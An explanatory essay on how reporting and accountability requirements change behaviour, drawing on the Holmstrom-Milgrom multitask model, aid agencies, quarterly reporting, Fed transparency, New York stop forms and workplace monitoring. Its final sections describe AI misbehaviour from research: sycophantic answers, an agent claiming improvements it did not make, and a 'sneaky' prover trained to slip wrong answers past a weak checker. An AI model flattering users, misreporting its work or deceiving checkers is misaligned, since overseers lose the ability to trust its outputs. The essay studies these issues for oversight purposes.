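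This advice is compatible with the warning about status updates because the agent is instructed to record its plan through the tool and not to message the user about it mid-task. Under the most common stopping rule, a run continues after a tool call but ends when the agent sends a message without one. An overseer can therefore get updates by reading the plan, without making the agent pause to send them.

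*PABU* (2026) trains an agent to judge before each action whether it has finished the current stage, and to write a new progress description only when it has. The agent relies on these short descriptions instead of a long record of everything it has tried. Several failed attempts can share one description, which keeps the text short.

The shorter record makes the agent rely more on its own judgement, which can be badly wrong. Wang and colleagues cite a small study by Park and Choi (2026) in which an agent repeatedly tried to improve its work. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but most cycles produced no measurable gain.

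## When reports count towards rewards

A worker may also neglect part of a task on purpose because their reward depends on what they report. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores has good reason to spend class time on what the test covers. Even if the teacher is thinking clearly and reports the scores accurately, the pupils may learn less of everything else.

This can happen when two conditions hold. Pay, promotion or a budget depends on the report, and the report leaves out something that matters.

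### A bonus for one task out of two

The standard model comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores, since tests can measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking.

A simplified version with numbers shows the logic. Suppose a teacher has 10 hours a week to divide between tested and untested skills, and enjoys teaching both. After *t* hours on either one, another hour of it gives the teacher satisfaction worth 10 − *t* dollars, because the pleasure wears off. The school now adds a bonus for results on the test, which works out at a fixed amount per hour spent on tested skills. The teacher will shift time towards the test until an extra hour of either kind is equally attractive:

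10 − tested hours + bonus = 10 − untested hours

The two kinds of hours add up to 10, so:

tested hours = 5 + bonus ÷ 2

For each extra dollar of bonus, the teacher therefore moves half an hour from untested skills to tested ones. Suppose the pupils' benefit equals the hours spent on tested skills multiplied by the hours spent on untested ones, so they gain nothing if the teacher drops either kind of skill.

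| Bonus per tested hour | Tested hours | Untested hours | Benefit to pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| $4 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| $8 | 9 | 1 | 9 |

With the $8 bonus, the teacher works as long as before and doesn't cheat, but spends 80% more time on what the school can see, and the pupils benefit 64% less.

Holmstrom and Milgrom get an even starker result for a builder renovating a house. The owner can check whether the builder finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. In their model, the builder enjoys working up to a point and doesn't mind how the effort is divided. On a fixed fee, the builder will follow the owner's wishes, but even a small bonus for speed makes the builder put all the effort into speed. The best contract therefore has no bonus, although the owner could easily write one.

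Most real workers probably fall somewhere between the builder and the teacher. They may also work harder in total when there is a bonus, which the fixed 10 hours rule out. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula allows for this, and its central part amounts to:

gain from an extra reported hour = value of that hour − (hours displaced × value of a displaced hour)

An hour on tested skills might be worth $20 to the school and an hour on untested skills $30. If each extra tested hour displaces half an untested hour, the school gains $20 − $15 = $5, so a bonus is worth considering. If it displaces a full hour, the school loses $10. The rest of the formula makes the bonus smaller when the measure is noisy, because workers dislike having their pay depend on luck.

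However, if time spent on basic skills makes the harder ones easier to teach, rewarding the test helps both. So in the model, rewarding a report can do good as well as harm. The right reward for one task depends on how well the overseer can measure the other tasks that compete with it for the worker's time. For example, an employer who gets better at measuring quality can safely pay more for quantity.

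A worker can also raise the reported figure without doing any of the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a geography teacher in South Carolina who gave students the answers to statewide tests in 1989 to get a better performance rating. Developers may create the same conflict for an AI model if they reward it in training only for answers that a checker can verify.

The model explains some familiar arrangements, such as a magazine paying freelancers by the word and its staff reporters a fixed wage. But it explains them after the fact, and they could have other causes. We would need data to tell whether counting reports towards rewards makes an organisation worse at its job.

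### Why aid agencies need numbers

Foreign aid is a promising case to study because the same agencies build roads, train officials and fight corruption in very different countries. Their headquarters can't watch the work directly, so they set targets and require reports on progress towards them. Honig (2018), in *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, argues that the pressure to do this often comes from the parliament or board that controls the agency's money.

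An agency that fears for its budget needs to show results quickly and in a form that politicians can follow. To add up results from hundreds of projects, managers need staff everywhere to count the same things. An OECD review found that the US Agency for International Development (USAID) used about 200 standard indicators, down from 500, plus many custom ones. Once managers judge staff by these indicators, the indicators start to determine what staff do. Such an agency also has reason to impose strict rules because a single scandal in the field could make it lose political support.

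Field workers then have less use for what they know. Honig gives the example of a project that works with a country's youth ministry to train young people. A year in, a well-informed field worker senses that the minister is about to lose the job, and that the successor will sideline anything associated with the old minister. The sensible response is to see less of the minister and involve more career civil servants. But the worker can't prove any of this to headquarters. If every change of plan needs evidence and approval, the worker can't act on the hunch and has little reason to keep gathering this kind of knowledge.

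Unlike the teacher, who knew how to teach the untested skills and chose to spend less time on them, field workers under tight control may never learn what the project needs. The harm should be greatest where conditions change quickly, because a target set at the start will soon be out of date.

### What Honig found in 9,312 projects

To test this, Honig collected ratings of completed projects from nine agencies, including the World Bank, the European Commission and Britain's Department for International Development (DFID). The resulting public database has over 14,000 projects. The main analysis uses 9,312 of them, in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013.

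The analysis needs three measures:

- **Success** is the overall rating given to the project after it ended, by the agency's own staff, its evaluation office or an outside evaluator. Honig converted all ratings to a six-point scale, on which the average was 4.3.
- **Autonomy** is a score from 0 to 1 based on international surveys of how donors behave. It combines five indicators, such as whether the donor uses the recipient country's own financial systems and whether its funding is predictable. The nine agencies scored between 0.56 and 0.80.
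- **Unpredictability** is the country's score for that year on the State Fragility Index, which runs from 0 to 25 and covers security, governance, and economic and social development.

Projects did worse in more fragile countries, but the drop was much smaller for agencies with more autonomy. In Honig's basic model, each extra point of fragility changes a project's rating by:

−0.170 + (0.205 × autonomy)

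For each additional point of fragility, the model predicts that project ratings fall by 0.055 points for the least autonomous of the nine agencies and by 0.006 points for the most autonomous. Armenia scored 7 for fragility in 2014 and Nigeria scored 17. The least autonomous agency's projects would therefore be predicted to rate about 0.55 points lower in a country like Nigeria than in one like Armenia, and the most autonomous agency's only 0.06 points lower.

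The result remains but gets weaker when Honig accounts for differences between years, countries or sectors. Accounting for both country and sector reduces the 0.205 to 0.107, which meets only a lenient standard of statistical significance (p < 0.10). The gap between the two agencies' predicted declines shrinks from about half a point to about a quarter of a point.

### What the ratings can't settle

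Agencies rated their own projects, but Honig compares each project with others by the same agency, so the comparison doesn't change if an agency gives every project a point too much. The results would be wrong if the more autonomous agencies rated projects more generously in fragile countries than elsewhere, perhaps because nobody could check. Honig found almost the same pattern after accounting for who did the rating, and a search of World Bank archives broadly supported the Bank's ratings. Some bias of this kind could still remain, but there is no particular sign of it.

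Because the method compares each agency only with itself, it can't show that autonomous agencies do better than constrained ones in any country, only that their ratings fall less as fragility rises. *How Frequent Reporting of Quantitative Accountability Measures Can Undermine Bureaucratic Performance*, Honig's summary of the research for policymakers, published by Scholars Strategy Network, states more broadly that agencies achieve better outcomes when they have room to act independently. That broader claim has to rest on the case studies as well.

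A more serious problem is that the autonomy score doesn't measure reporting, since none of its five indicators counts reports, targets or hours of paperwork. An agency with a high score may also have more experienced staff or better local contacts, either of which would help in a fragile country. These explanations are hard to separate with only nine agencies. Honig used simple models for this reason, and checked that autonomous agencies weren't just choosing easier countries and sectors.

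The nine agencies are also the ones that rated their projects and were willing to share the ratings. They include none of the ten least autonomous agencies, where Honig's theory predicts the most harm. USAID, which ranked 30th of 33 for autonomy, is one of those missing. Honig relies on interviews for evidence on USAID and for a direct link between reporting and failure.

### Counting trainees in South Africa

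Honig did eight case studies of USAID and DFID projects in Liberia and South Africa. In a later post for the Center for Global Development, Honig concludes that excessive measurement harmed USAID's projects in both countries. Honig's earlier article describes only one pair of cases in detail, two South African projects from the mid-2000s that tried to make town governments better at tasks such as accounting and billing.

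USAID's contractors ran training sessions in which a trainer arrived on an agreed day, taught in a conference room, and recorded how many people came. One person involved called this counting "bums on seats". The attendance numbers were accurate, but the people running the project saw very little evidence that the training worked, and one said the team had a clear sense at the time that it was failing. The head of implementation towards the end of the project said they chose indicators that were easy to count and chased numbers to reach the target.

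DFID also used contractors and required reports, but its advisers lived in the towns for two or three years, set their own specific goals, and reported on them in words that headquarters couldn't easily verify. The advisers often found ways to improve how a town worked, and both they and the towns' staff described some lasting changes in practice, but Honig doesn't call the project an overwhelming success.

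The interviews also support Honig's account of where the pressure came from. People who had worked with USAID talked about hostility in Congress and the yearly fight for funding. In the South African interviews, the word "Congress" came up thirteen times and "Parliament" once. One contractor said USAID pushed projects to "document more than do".

It's hard to tell how much of the difference was due to reporting. A resident adviser would probably achieve more than a visiting trainer even if both had to count attendance. Honig would reply that USAID settled on training sessions partly because they produced figures it could check. USAID eventually placed some advisers in the towns, but they had to report things like meetings held and guidelines drafted. That suggests the reporting rules limited the advisers too, though a comparison of two projects can't show by how much.

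The case is also a slightly awkward fit for a theory about unpredictability, because South Africa was relatively stable. Honig presents it as a hard test that the theory passes. But the kind of work may have mattered more than the country. Nobody could measure by counting whether a town's finance office had become more competent, so a target based on attendance would have been misleading in any country.

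### Quarterly accounts and company investment

Company accounts are a cleaner test, because the law changed how often firms had to report. Managers' pay and job security often depend on the share price, and investors react to profits in the latest accounts. A new factory costs money now and may not pay off for years. If the next report is due in three months instead of twelve, a manager may delay building it.

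US regulators moved companies from annual to half-yearly reports in 1955 and to quarterly ones in 1970, according to the Cato Institute (2020). Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018), in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, used these changes to compare firms that had to start reporting more often with similar firms whose schedule stayed the same. They subtracted the change in investment at the second group from the change at the first, which cancels out anything that affected both equally, such as a recession.

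Firms that had to report more often cut their annual capital investment by about 1.5% to 1.9% of total assets, according to Accounting Today's *Researchers find quarterly reporting leads to corporate myopia*. In one check by Kraft and colleagues, the affected firms had been investing 9.6% of their assets a year, and the estimated drop was 1.8 percentage points, or nearly a fifth of that investment. Investment by the affected firms and the comparison firms showed no sign of diverging in the two years before the change.

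A fall in investment isn't necessarily bad. Supporters of frequent reporting argue that it stops managers from wasting money. *How Frequent Financial Reporting Can Cause Managerial Short-Termism* (Ramtohul, 2014) summarises theoretical work in which more frequent reports can discourage unattractive projects but also encourage short-term thinking, so the best frequency depends on which effect is larger.

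Kraft and colleagues tried to tell whether reports prevented waste or caused short-termism by looking at which firms cut back. Firms with plenty of spare cash can most easily waste it, so they should have cut the most if reports were preventing waste. Firms short of cash depend more on pleasing investors, so short-termism should have led them to cut more. Firms that paid no dividends, a rough sign of tight finances, cut investment by 4.6% of assets, while dividend payers barely changed (0.2%, indistinguishable from zero). Two other ways of dividing the firms gave similar results, but dividing them by size did not, because large firms cut almost as much as small ones. The study also found that operating efficiency and sales growth later declined, according to CPA Practice Advisor, which would be unexpected if firms had mainly dropped their worst projects.

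In Britain, by contrast, Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal found no significant change in investment when companies had to start issuing quarterly updates in 2007, or when some stopped after the requirement ended in 2014. The British updates could be short descriptions without full accounts, so they may have put less pressure on managers than the American reports did. Investors in 2007 also had many more ways to follow a company between reports than they had in 1955. The American study is therefore good evidence that frequent reports can reduce investment, but a poor basis for predicting how much investment would rise if a country stopped requiring them today.

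The United States may soon provide a newer test. On 5 May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's financial markets, proposed giving public companies the option to file half-yearly reports instead of quarterly ones, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests* cites a count by Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor, in which 99.5% of more than 170,000 original comment letters opposed the plan as of 8 August.

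In late November, when the plan was still a proposal, Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) presented four business professors' view that the plan overstates the benefits of half-yearly reporting and understates the harms. Opponents can be right about that even if quarterly reports do reduce investment, because investors lose information when reports come less often.

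If the SEC adopts the rule, the short-termism argument predicts that investment will rise most at companies short of cash, while the waste argument predicts more bad projects at companies with plenty of cash. Both predictions will be harder to test than they were with data from the 1950s, because companies will choose their own reporting schedule, and those planning large investments may switch first.

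### Where rewarding the count should work

Local discretion has drawbacks too. Field workers far from headquarters can favour their friends, pursue their own plans or make mistakes that nobody notices. Honig gives policing as a contested example, since relying on officers' judgement can lead to unequal treatment by race, although it's unclear whether tighter control improves outcomes. Some work also goes best when everybody does it the same way. Reports that affect pay or budgets give people a reason to follow the procedure and headquarters a chance to catch those who don't.

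According to the Scholars Strategy Network brief, tighter control was associated with better outcomes when agencies delivered medicines or built roads. An overseer can measure the road's length and send an engineer to test the surface. Managers can usually plan the work, and a contractor who has built a good road has done nearly everything the agency wanted. The brief recommends managing by numbers more often for such tasks, including vaccine delivery.

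Even there, the count has to cover enough of the job. If a clinic's budget depends only on the number of vaccine doses given, its staff may stay in town, where they can reach more people per day, and never visit remote villages. In the formula's terms, an extra dose in town displaces a visit that may be worth more. Adding a target for villages would fix this if somebody can check it. A target that nobody can check would mostly give the staff another number to produce.

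Rewarding a report should therefore improve the work when the reported figure covers nearly everything that matters, when workers can raise it only by doing the job well, and when headquarters knows in advance what a good job looks like. It should degrade the work when an important part of the job goes unreported and competes for the same hours, or when success depends on local knowledge that workers can't prove. Unpredictable conditions make harm more likely, but as South Africa shows, it can also happen in a stable country if the target is a poor measure of the goal.

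Many jobs combine work that is easy to measure with work that isn't. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, it is better to split the two where possible, so that one person does the measurable tasks for a strong reward and another does the rest for a fixed wage. A school could have one teacher for tested skills and another for writing and discussion. But an aid worker's job can't be split this way if the worker has to build trust with a mayor to find out which training the town needs. In the model, rewards for the reported part of such a job should be weak, even if the worker then does less of it.

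## When a decision must be justified to others

A reporting requirement can change a decision even when nobody's bonus depends on the report. Someone who expects to explain a choice may look for one that is easy to explain. That can lead to a worse choice, but preparing a defence can also expose a mistake in time to fix it. Psychologists call the expectation of having to explain a choice "accountability", and have studied for decades when it helps.

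### Who is asking, and when

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the experiments up to that point. They concluded that accountability is most likely to make people think harder and more self-critically if they learn of it before they form an opinion, and if their audience:

- has views they don't know;
- wants an accurate answer;
- cares about how they reach the decision more than about a particular result;
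- is reasonably well informed;
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

If any of these conditions is missing, people can often satisfy their audience with less careful thought. For example, an employee who knows what the boss thinks can simply agree. An employee who doesn't know has to prepare for objections from several sides, and so has to examine the evidence more carefully.

People tend to become defensive when they have to justify a decision they have already committed to. They put their effort into justifying it and can end up more attached to it than before. In an early experiment, Philip Tetlock had people read the evidence in a criminal case. Readers normally give too much weight to whatever they see first. Those who knew in advance that they would have to justify their verdict avoided this, but those who found out only after reading the evidence did not.

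Thinking harder helps when people have been careless, but not when they lack a skill, such as knowing how to allow for a small sample. It can even make judgement worse. Someone who has to justify a prediction of a student's grades may take irrelevant personal details into account, because ignoring information is hard to defend. People who must justify a choice are also drawn to compromise options, which are easy to defend to almost anybody.

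Most of this research used students in laboratories, and real managers usually know their audience much better. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) had staff from several advertising agencies take part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise either the most accurate information or whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to.

### Answering for the method or for the result

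An overseer can hold a worker accountable for following a sound method or for getting a good result. In early experiments, accountability for the method worked better. Results depend partly on luck, so people who answer for them may feel pressure without learning how to do better. Brtek and Motowidlo (2002) found the same pattern when they asked people to judge job candidates from recorded interviews. The judgements predicted job performance better when people had to answer for their method, and worse when they had to answer for their accuracy.

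A longer test gave the opposite result. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be held accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. Those held accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those held accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But the reasoning group shared knowledge more effectively, which helped others forecast better.

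The experiments' results may conflict because the experiments differed in length. In a single session, people held accountable for results have no chance to learn from them. Over ten months, forecasters could see which of their habits worked, and those held accountable for accuracy were free to drop recommended methods that didn't work. An overseer who rarely finds out how decisions turned out can't rely on this kind of learning.

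### Why an adviser might ignore good information

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows that an overseer who sees both a decision and its result doesn't always do better than one who sees only the result. In the paper's model, an expert wants only to look competent and doesn't know how competent they are.

Suppose an investment adviser has to put a client's money into either shares or bonds. Each does better half the time, and half of all advisers are skilled. A skilled adviser's information always points to shares when shares will do better, but it is no better than a coin toss when bonds will do better. An unskilled adviser's information is always a coin toss.

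An adviser who follows this information will choose correctly in 5 cases out of 8. When the information points to bonds, bonds will do better with a probability of two-thirds, so the client would want the adviser to buy them. But if the adviser buys bonds and shares do better, the client will know that the adviser is unskilled, because a skilled one never makes that mistake. Wrongly buying shares would not reveal a lack of skill, since skilled and unskilled advisers make that mistake equally often.

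The table shows this adviser's prospects if clients expect advisers to follow their own information. Reputation is the average probability that the client will assign to the adviser being skilled.

| | Buys bonds, as the information suggests | Buys shares anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of making the better choice | 67% | 33% |
| Reputation if the client sees only the result | 51% | 42% |
| Reputation if the client also sees the choice | 33% | 56% |

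If the client sees only whether the investment succeeded, the adviser protects their reputation by trying to succeed, and so buys bonds. If the client can also see what the adviser bought, the adviser does better by ignoring the information and buying shares. The reputation figures here use a one-in-three chance that an adviser who fails is skilled. Prat gives two in five, which appears to be a slip because the figures would then not average one half.

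Clients will eventually realise that every adviser buys shares regardless of what the adviser knows. Shares are the right choice only half the time, so insisting on seeing the decision has made the clients' investments worse. It has also left clients unable to tell good advisers from bad ones, because they all make the same choice.

The result depends on skilled advisers being better at recognising one kind of case than the other. If they could also recognise at least three-quarters of the cases in which bonds would do better, buying bonds would no longer reflect so badly on them. Advisers would then follow their information even with the client watching, and the client would learn more about their skill. So the argument applies where one decision looks much more expert than the other, as when an experienced doctor is expected to spot a rare disease and doing nothing looks like ignorance.

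Advisers in the model also can't explain their advice. A real adviser could show the client the evidence for bonds, and if the client could check it, the adviser would have less reason to recommend shares for self-protection. Requiring a written justification should therefore do less harm when others can check the reasons. If the adviser is relying on a hunch, as Honig's field workers often were, having to justify it may leave the problem as bad as before.

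Prat suggests that the model could help explain why American pension funds did worse than mutual funds in a 1992 study by Lakonishok and colleagues. Pension fund managers explained their strategy to professional investors, whereas people usually chose mutual funds by their yearly returns. This fits the model, but the two kinds of fund differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be a real test.

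### When the Federal Reserve's discussions became public

An unexpected discovery at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, came closer to a test. Its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, had recorded its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes. Members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, most of them learned that typed transcripts of every meeting still existed. Under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members could expect the same for their future remarks.

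The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, checked this by analysing transcripts from the four years before and after the change. Nobody had to write anything new, so the change in behaviour came entirely from knowing that outsiders would read the discussion.

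Meetings did become more scripted. When members discussed what to do about interest rates, each spoke about 30% more words on average but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. They also used 45% more numbers. But the economy and the committee's habits also changed over these years, so a simple before-and-after comparison has the same problem as the Chicago police figures.

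Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. Newcomers have more to prove, so publication should affect them more, whereas a recession or a new editing policy should affect everyone. The table shows how newcomers' behaviour changed relative to that of colleagues with 20 more years' experience in the Federal Reserve system. Changes are given as percentages of the average before publication.

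| | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | +48% | +78% |
| Separate statements | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | Not measured | +3.5% |

In the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, newcomers brought more data and covered topics that their colleagues didn't. Hansen and colleagues read this as better preparation. In the discussion of interest rates, which opens with the chairman's proposal, newcomers joined less in the back-and-forth, kept to fewer topics and became slightly less likely to disagree. So publication seems to have increased both effort and conformity.

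To find out which mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured how well each member's topics predicted what others would talk about later. Newcomers became more influential by this measure, including with Greenspan, which suggests they had more useful things to say. But colleagues may pick up a topic because it sounds impressive, and the study didn't test whether the committee set interest rates any better.

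The evidence on preparation and conformity also has weak points. When Hansen and colleagues reran the analysis with all members as if the change had happened in 1990, newcomers' use of numbers in the discussion of the economy appeared to rise by 38%. That figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it is close enough to the 48% in the table to be a concern. The team also estimated dissent from the topics members talked about. When they instead used an earlier study's hand-coded record of who had voiced disagreement, the difference between newcomers and veterans was no longer significant, though it pointed the same way.

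### Written reasons for street stops in New York

The clearest case of people making better decisions because they had to justify them comes from New York. The city's police recorded nearly 700,000 street stops in 2011, and about nine out of ten stops between 2008 and 2012 led to neither an arrest nor a summons. Officers recorded each stop on a form that was mostly tick boxes. They were also supposed to write the details in their notebooks, but didn't have to hand the notebooks in after a shift.

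On 5 March 2013, the chief of patrol ordered officers to write down why they had stopped each person and give their supervisors a copy after every shift. The day before, lawyers suing the city over the stops had asked a court for a very similar change. The lawyers had been requesting it for ten years and didn't expect to get it, so officers had little reason to change their behaviour in advance.

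In *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform* (2018), Mummolo used this sudden order to measure the requirement's effect. The study covers about 830,000 stops from 2008 to 2015 in which officers suspected someone of carrying an illegal weapon. Before the order, officers found such a weapon, usually a knife, in about 3.5% of these stops.

The Chicago research used monthly counts, but Mummolo had the date of every stop, so he could look for a jump on the day of the order. Crime, staffing and public opinion are unlikely to have changed sharply that day.

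The share of stops that produced a weapon rose immediately, by between 1 and 5 percentage points depending on the statistical model. The highest estimate compares all the years before the order with all the years after it, so it also reflects the effects of later events. Even the lowest, more cautious estimate would mean that the share rose by more than a quarter.

The rate rose because officers made fewer stops. Using the 100 days on either side of the order, the eight estimates of the drop ranged from 31 to 121 weapon stops a day, and five were statistically significant. The number of stops in which officers found a weapon didn't change detectably. Suppose officers found 35 weapons in 1,000 stops. If they gave up 400 stops that would have turned up nothing, they would still find 35 weapons, and the success rate would rise from 3.5% to 5.8%.

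### Could something else explain the improvement?

Officers may choose better simply because they make fewer stops. *Do Cops Know Who to Stop?* found that success rates rose when stops fell, because officers could concentrate on the most suspicious people. Epp and Erhardt (2020) found that police in Fayetteville, North Carolina, turned up similar amounts of contraband with fewer searches. A limit on stops might therefore have worked as well as requiring officers to justify them. Mummolo replies that New York's stops had also fallen sharply in 2012, with almost no change in the share that found weapons. This is decent evidence that the order did more than reduce the number of stops, though it comes from one earlier decline.

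Officers could also have made the figures look better by recording failed weapon stops under another suspected crime, but Mummolo found no sign of this. Stops for other suspected crimes also fell, and the share of them that turned up a weapon stayed about the same. If officers had relabelled many failed stops, that share would have fallen.

It's harder to rule out that officers left unsuccessful stops unrecorded. Mummolo argues that hiding a stop was riskier than reporting an unsuccessful one, and found almost the same improvement among officers in uniform, whom the public can identify more easily. But this check relies on officers' view, given in interviews, that uniformed colleagues hide fewer stops. Later evidence gives some reason for doubt. The Thurgood Marshall Institute's *Analyzing the first year of NYC police encounter data* cites a 2024 monitor's report on widespread under-reporting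 of stops, and *Simulating Reform* (2026) questions whether stops declined as much as official statistics suggest. Neither shows that hiding jumped on 5 March 2013, which would be needed to explain Mummolo's result.

Mummolo found no increase in homicides after the order. Police found fewer weapons in the following months and years, but the cause is unclear because much else had changed by then, including a court defeat for the city and a new mayor. There is no evidence that the order closed the racial gap in success rates, one of the critics' objections, and there is some sign that the improvement was larger in neighbourhoods with more white residents.

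The order met several of the conditions in Lerner and Tetlock's review. Officers knew before each stop that they would have to explain it, and their supervisors had a legitimate reason to ask. Most importantly, officers could avoid the report by letting the person walk on. That made the requirement a good way to reduce unnecessary stops, but the same pressure would be harmful in a job where people already act too rarely.

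Fear of punishment may have changed officers' minds more than writing down reasons did. Several of the six officers Mummolo interviewed described that fear more than any new habit of reflection, and one recalled thinking, "They're really watching us now."

### Being watched without having to write

Research on workplaces gives little support to the idea that, if being watched is what matters, overseers could get the benefit without asking for reports, by installing cameras or software or standing where they can see the work.

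In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a Chinese factory that made mobile phones on long, open floors, where managers could see every production line. Three Chinese students took jobs there as ordinary workers and secretly recorded what they saw. They found that workers had faster ways of doing the job, but hid them and pretended to follow the rules when managers came near, because explaining an unofficial method would have taken time and might have caused trouble.

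Bernstein then put curtains around some of the lines and compared them with lines left open. Output behind the curtains rose by roughly 10 to 15% and stayed higher over the five-month study. Workers could experiment and switch tasks without being watched, and they had fewer distractions.

The curtains hid how the workers did the job, but managers could still see how much they produced. Prat's model also favours this arrangement, but for a different reason. Prat's adviser ignores good information to impress the client, while the factory workers used a better method only in private. The experiment covered a few lines in one factory, and a curtain may also make a team feel closer, so the 10 to 15% figure is a poor guide to what privacy would do elsewhere.

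Electronic monitoring makes little difference to performance on average. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) found this by combining 70 samples of workers and experimental participants.

| Outcome | Correlation with electronic monitoring |
|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
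| Counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting time or resources | 0.09 |

A correlation of 0.11 is small, corresponding to about 1% of the variation in stress. But employers usually introduce monitoring to improve performance and prevent misconduct, and on average it seems to do neither. Some of the studies only observed workplaces, so part of the link with misconduct may exist because employers monitor staff who already cause problems. Stress also appeared to be worse when monitoring came with performance targets.

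Ravid, White and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and found that it raises stress whatever form it takes. Workers had better attitudes when employers were open about the monitoring and made it less intrusive.

An average near zero can combine gains in some jobs with losses in others. In one experiment that Siegel and colleagues describe, airline captains used less fuel when they were monitored and had a target to meet. An earlier version of the other analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), found no performance gain from monitoring without an explicit purpose. These findings may help explain why the New York order worked when so much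 monitoring doesn't. Officers knew exactly which decision their supervisors would question and how to avoid the question, whereas workers learn very little about what to do differently from software that counts their keystrokes all day.

None of this isolates the effect of writing. A direct test would compare people who write reasons that nobody will read, people who write reasons for a supervisor, and people whom a supervisor watches without asking for reasons. If the first group improved, the benefit would come from having to think the decision through.

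### Language models and their audiences

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that AI assistants tailored their answers to opinions the user had expressed, and often gave up correct answers when the user questioned them. The paper traced this partly to training on human ratings, since people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that is right. An agent that knows its overseer's view may therefore conform to it, as people do.

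Models can also stick to their earlier decisions. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had models answer a question, receive advice and then answer again. The researchers could hide a model's first answer from it, which is impossible with a person. Models were less likely to change their answer when they could see their first one, but they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted it.

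Even when an overseer follows the advice to ask for an explanation only after the decision, a model that can see its first answer may defend it, or may abandon a correct answer if it interprets the request as criticism. An overseer who wants a second opinion would do better to give the problem to a fresh copy of the model, without the first answer or any hint of the overseer's view.

These experiments test disagreement and commitment, so they don't measure the effect of a demand for justification alone. To do so, an experimenter could give a model the same decisions with no request for reasons, with a request for reasons that nobody will read, and with a request for reasons that a reviewer will check. Varying what the model knows about the reviewer's opinion would show whether the request makes it more careful or more agreeable.

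## Training AI models to give checkable answers

An operator who asks for explanations in a prompt can delete the request if explaining reduces accuracy too much, because the prompt doesn't change the model. A developer can instead build the requirement into training by rewarding answers that a weaker checker can verify. The model then learns to solve problems in whatever way earns the reward, and any loss of accuracy persists even when nobody reads the explanation. Like a teacher's bonus for test scores, the reward can divert effort from the real goal. But here the developer usually knows the right answers to the training problems and can reward correctness too.

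Developers have a reason to train models to give checkable answers, because rewarding correctness alone can make solutions hard to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model on grade-school maths, rewarding only correctness. Its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on. They struggled most on problems the model often got wrong, where an overseer most needs to spot mistakes.

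### The prover-verifier game

The remedy that Kirchner and colleagues tested is a game between a strong model, the prover, and a much weaker one, the checker or verifier. The prover plays two roles, depending on its instructions. As the solver, it tries to give a correct answer that convinces the checker. As the "sneaky" prover, it argues for a wrong answer and tries to get that past the checker. Each round has four steps:

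1. The developer takes solutions to problems with known answers, half of them right and half wrong, and trains the checker to score the right ones higher.
2. The prover repeatedly writes solutions to a different set of problems in both roles, and the checker scores them.
3. The developer rewards the solver for answers that are correct and convincing, and the sneaky prover for answers that are wrong and convincing.
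4. The developer mixes solutions from the newly trained prover into the checker's training material, returns both models to their starting point, and begins the next round.

Training includes a sneaky prover to keep the checker from judging solutions by style. A wrong answer can sound as confident as a right one, so a checker trained on enough sneaky solutions has to rely on something other than tone. The solver then needs to show steps that would be hard to imitate in a wrong solution.

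Ideally, the solver is always right and the checker always accepts its solutions (completeness), and the checker rejects every wrong solution that a model like the solver could write (soundness). Kirchner and colleagues prove that, for idealised players, an outcome of the game is stable exactly when it has both properties, though real models only approximate this.

The terms "prover" and "verifier" come from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover before accepting a claim. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), AI researchers have used prover-verifier games mainly for training. A user may therefore get an answer from the trained prover that no verifier has checked.

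### The legibility tax

Kim and Lee note in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) that the solver trained in this game reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for a model trained only for correctness. This gap is the legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when trained to give answers that a weaker checker can verify. In return, people judged the solver's work about as accurately as they had judged the original model's, even though the solver got far more problems right.

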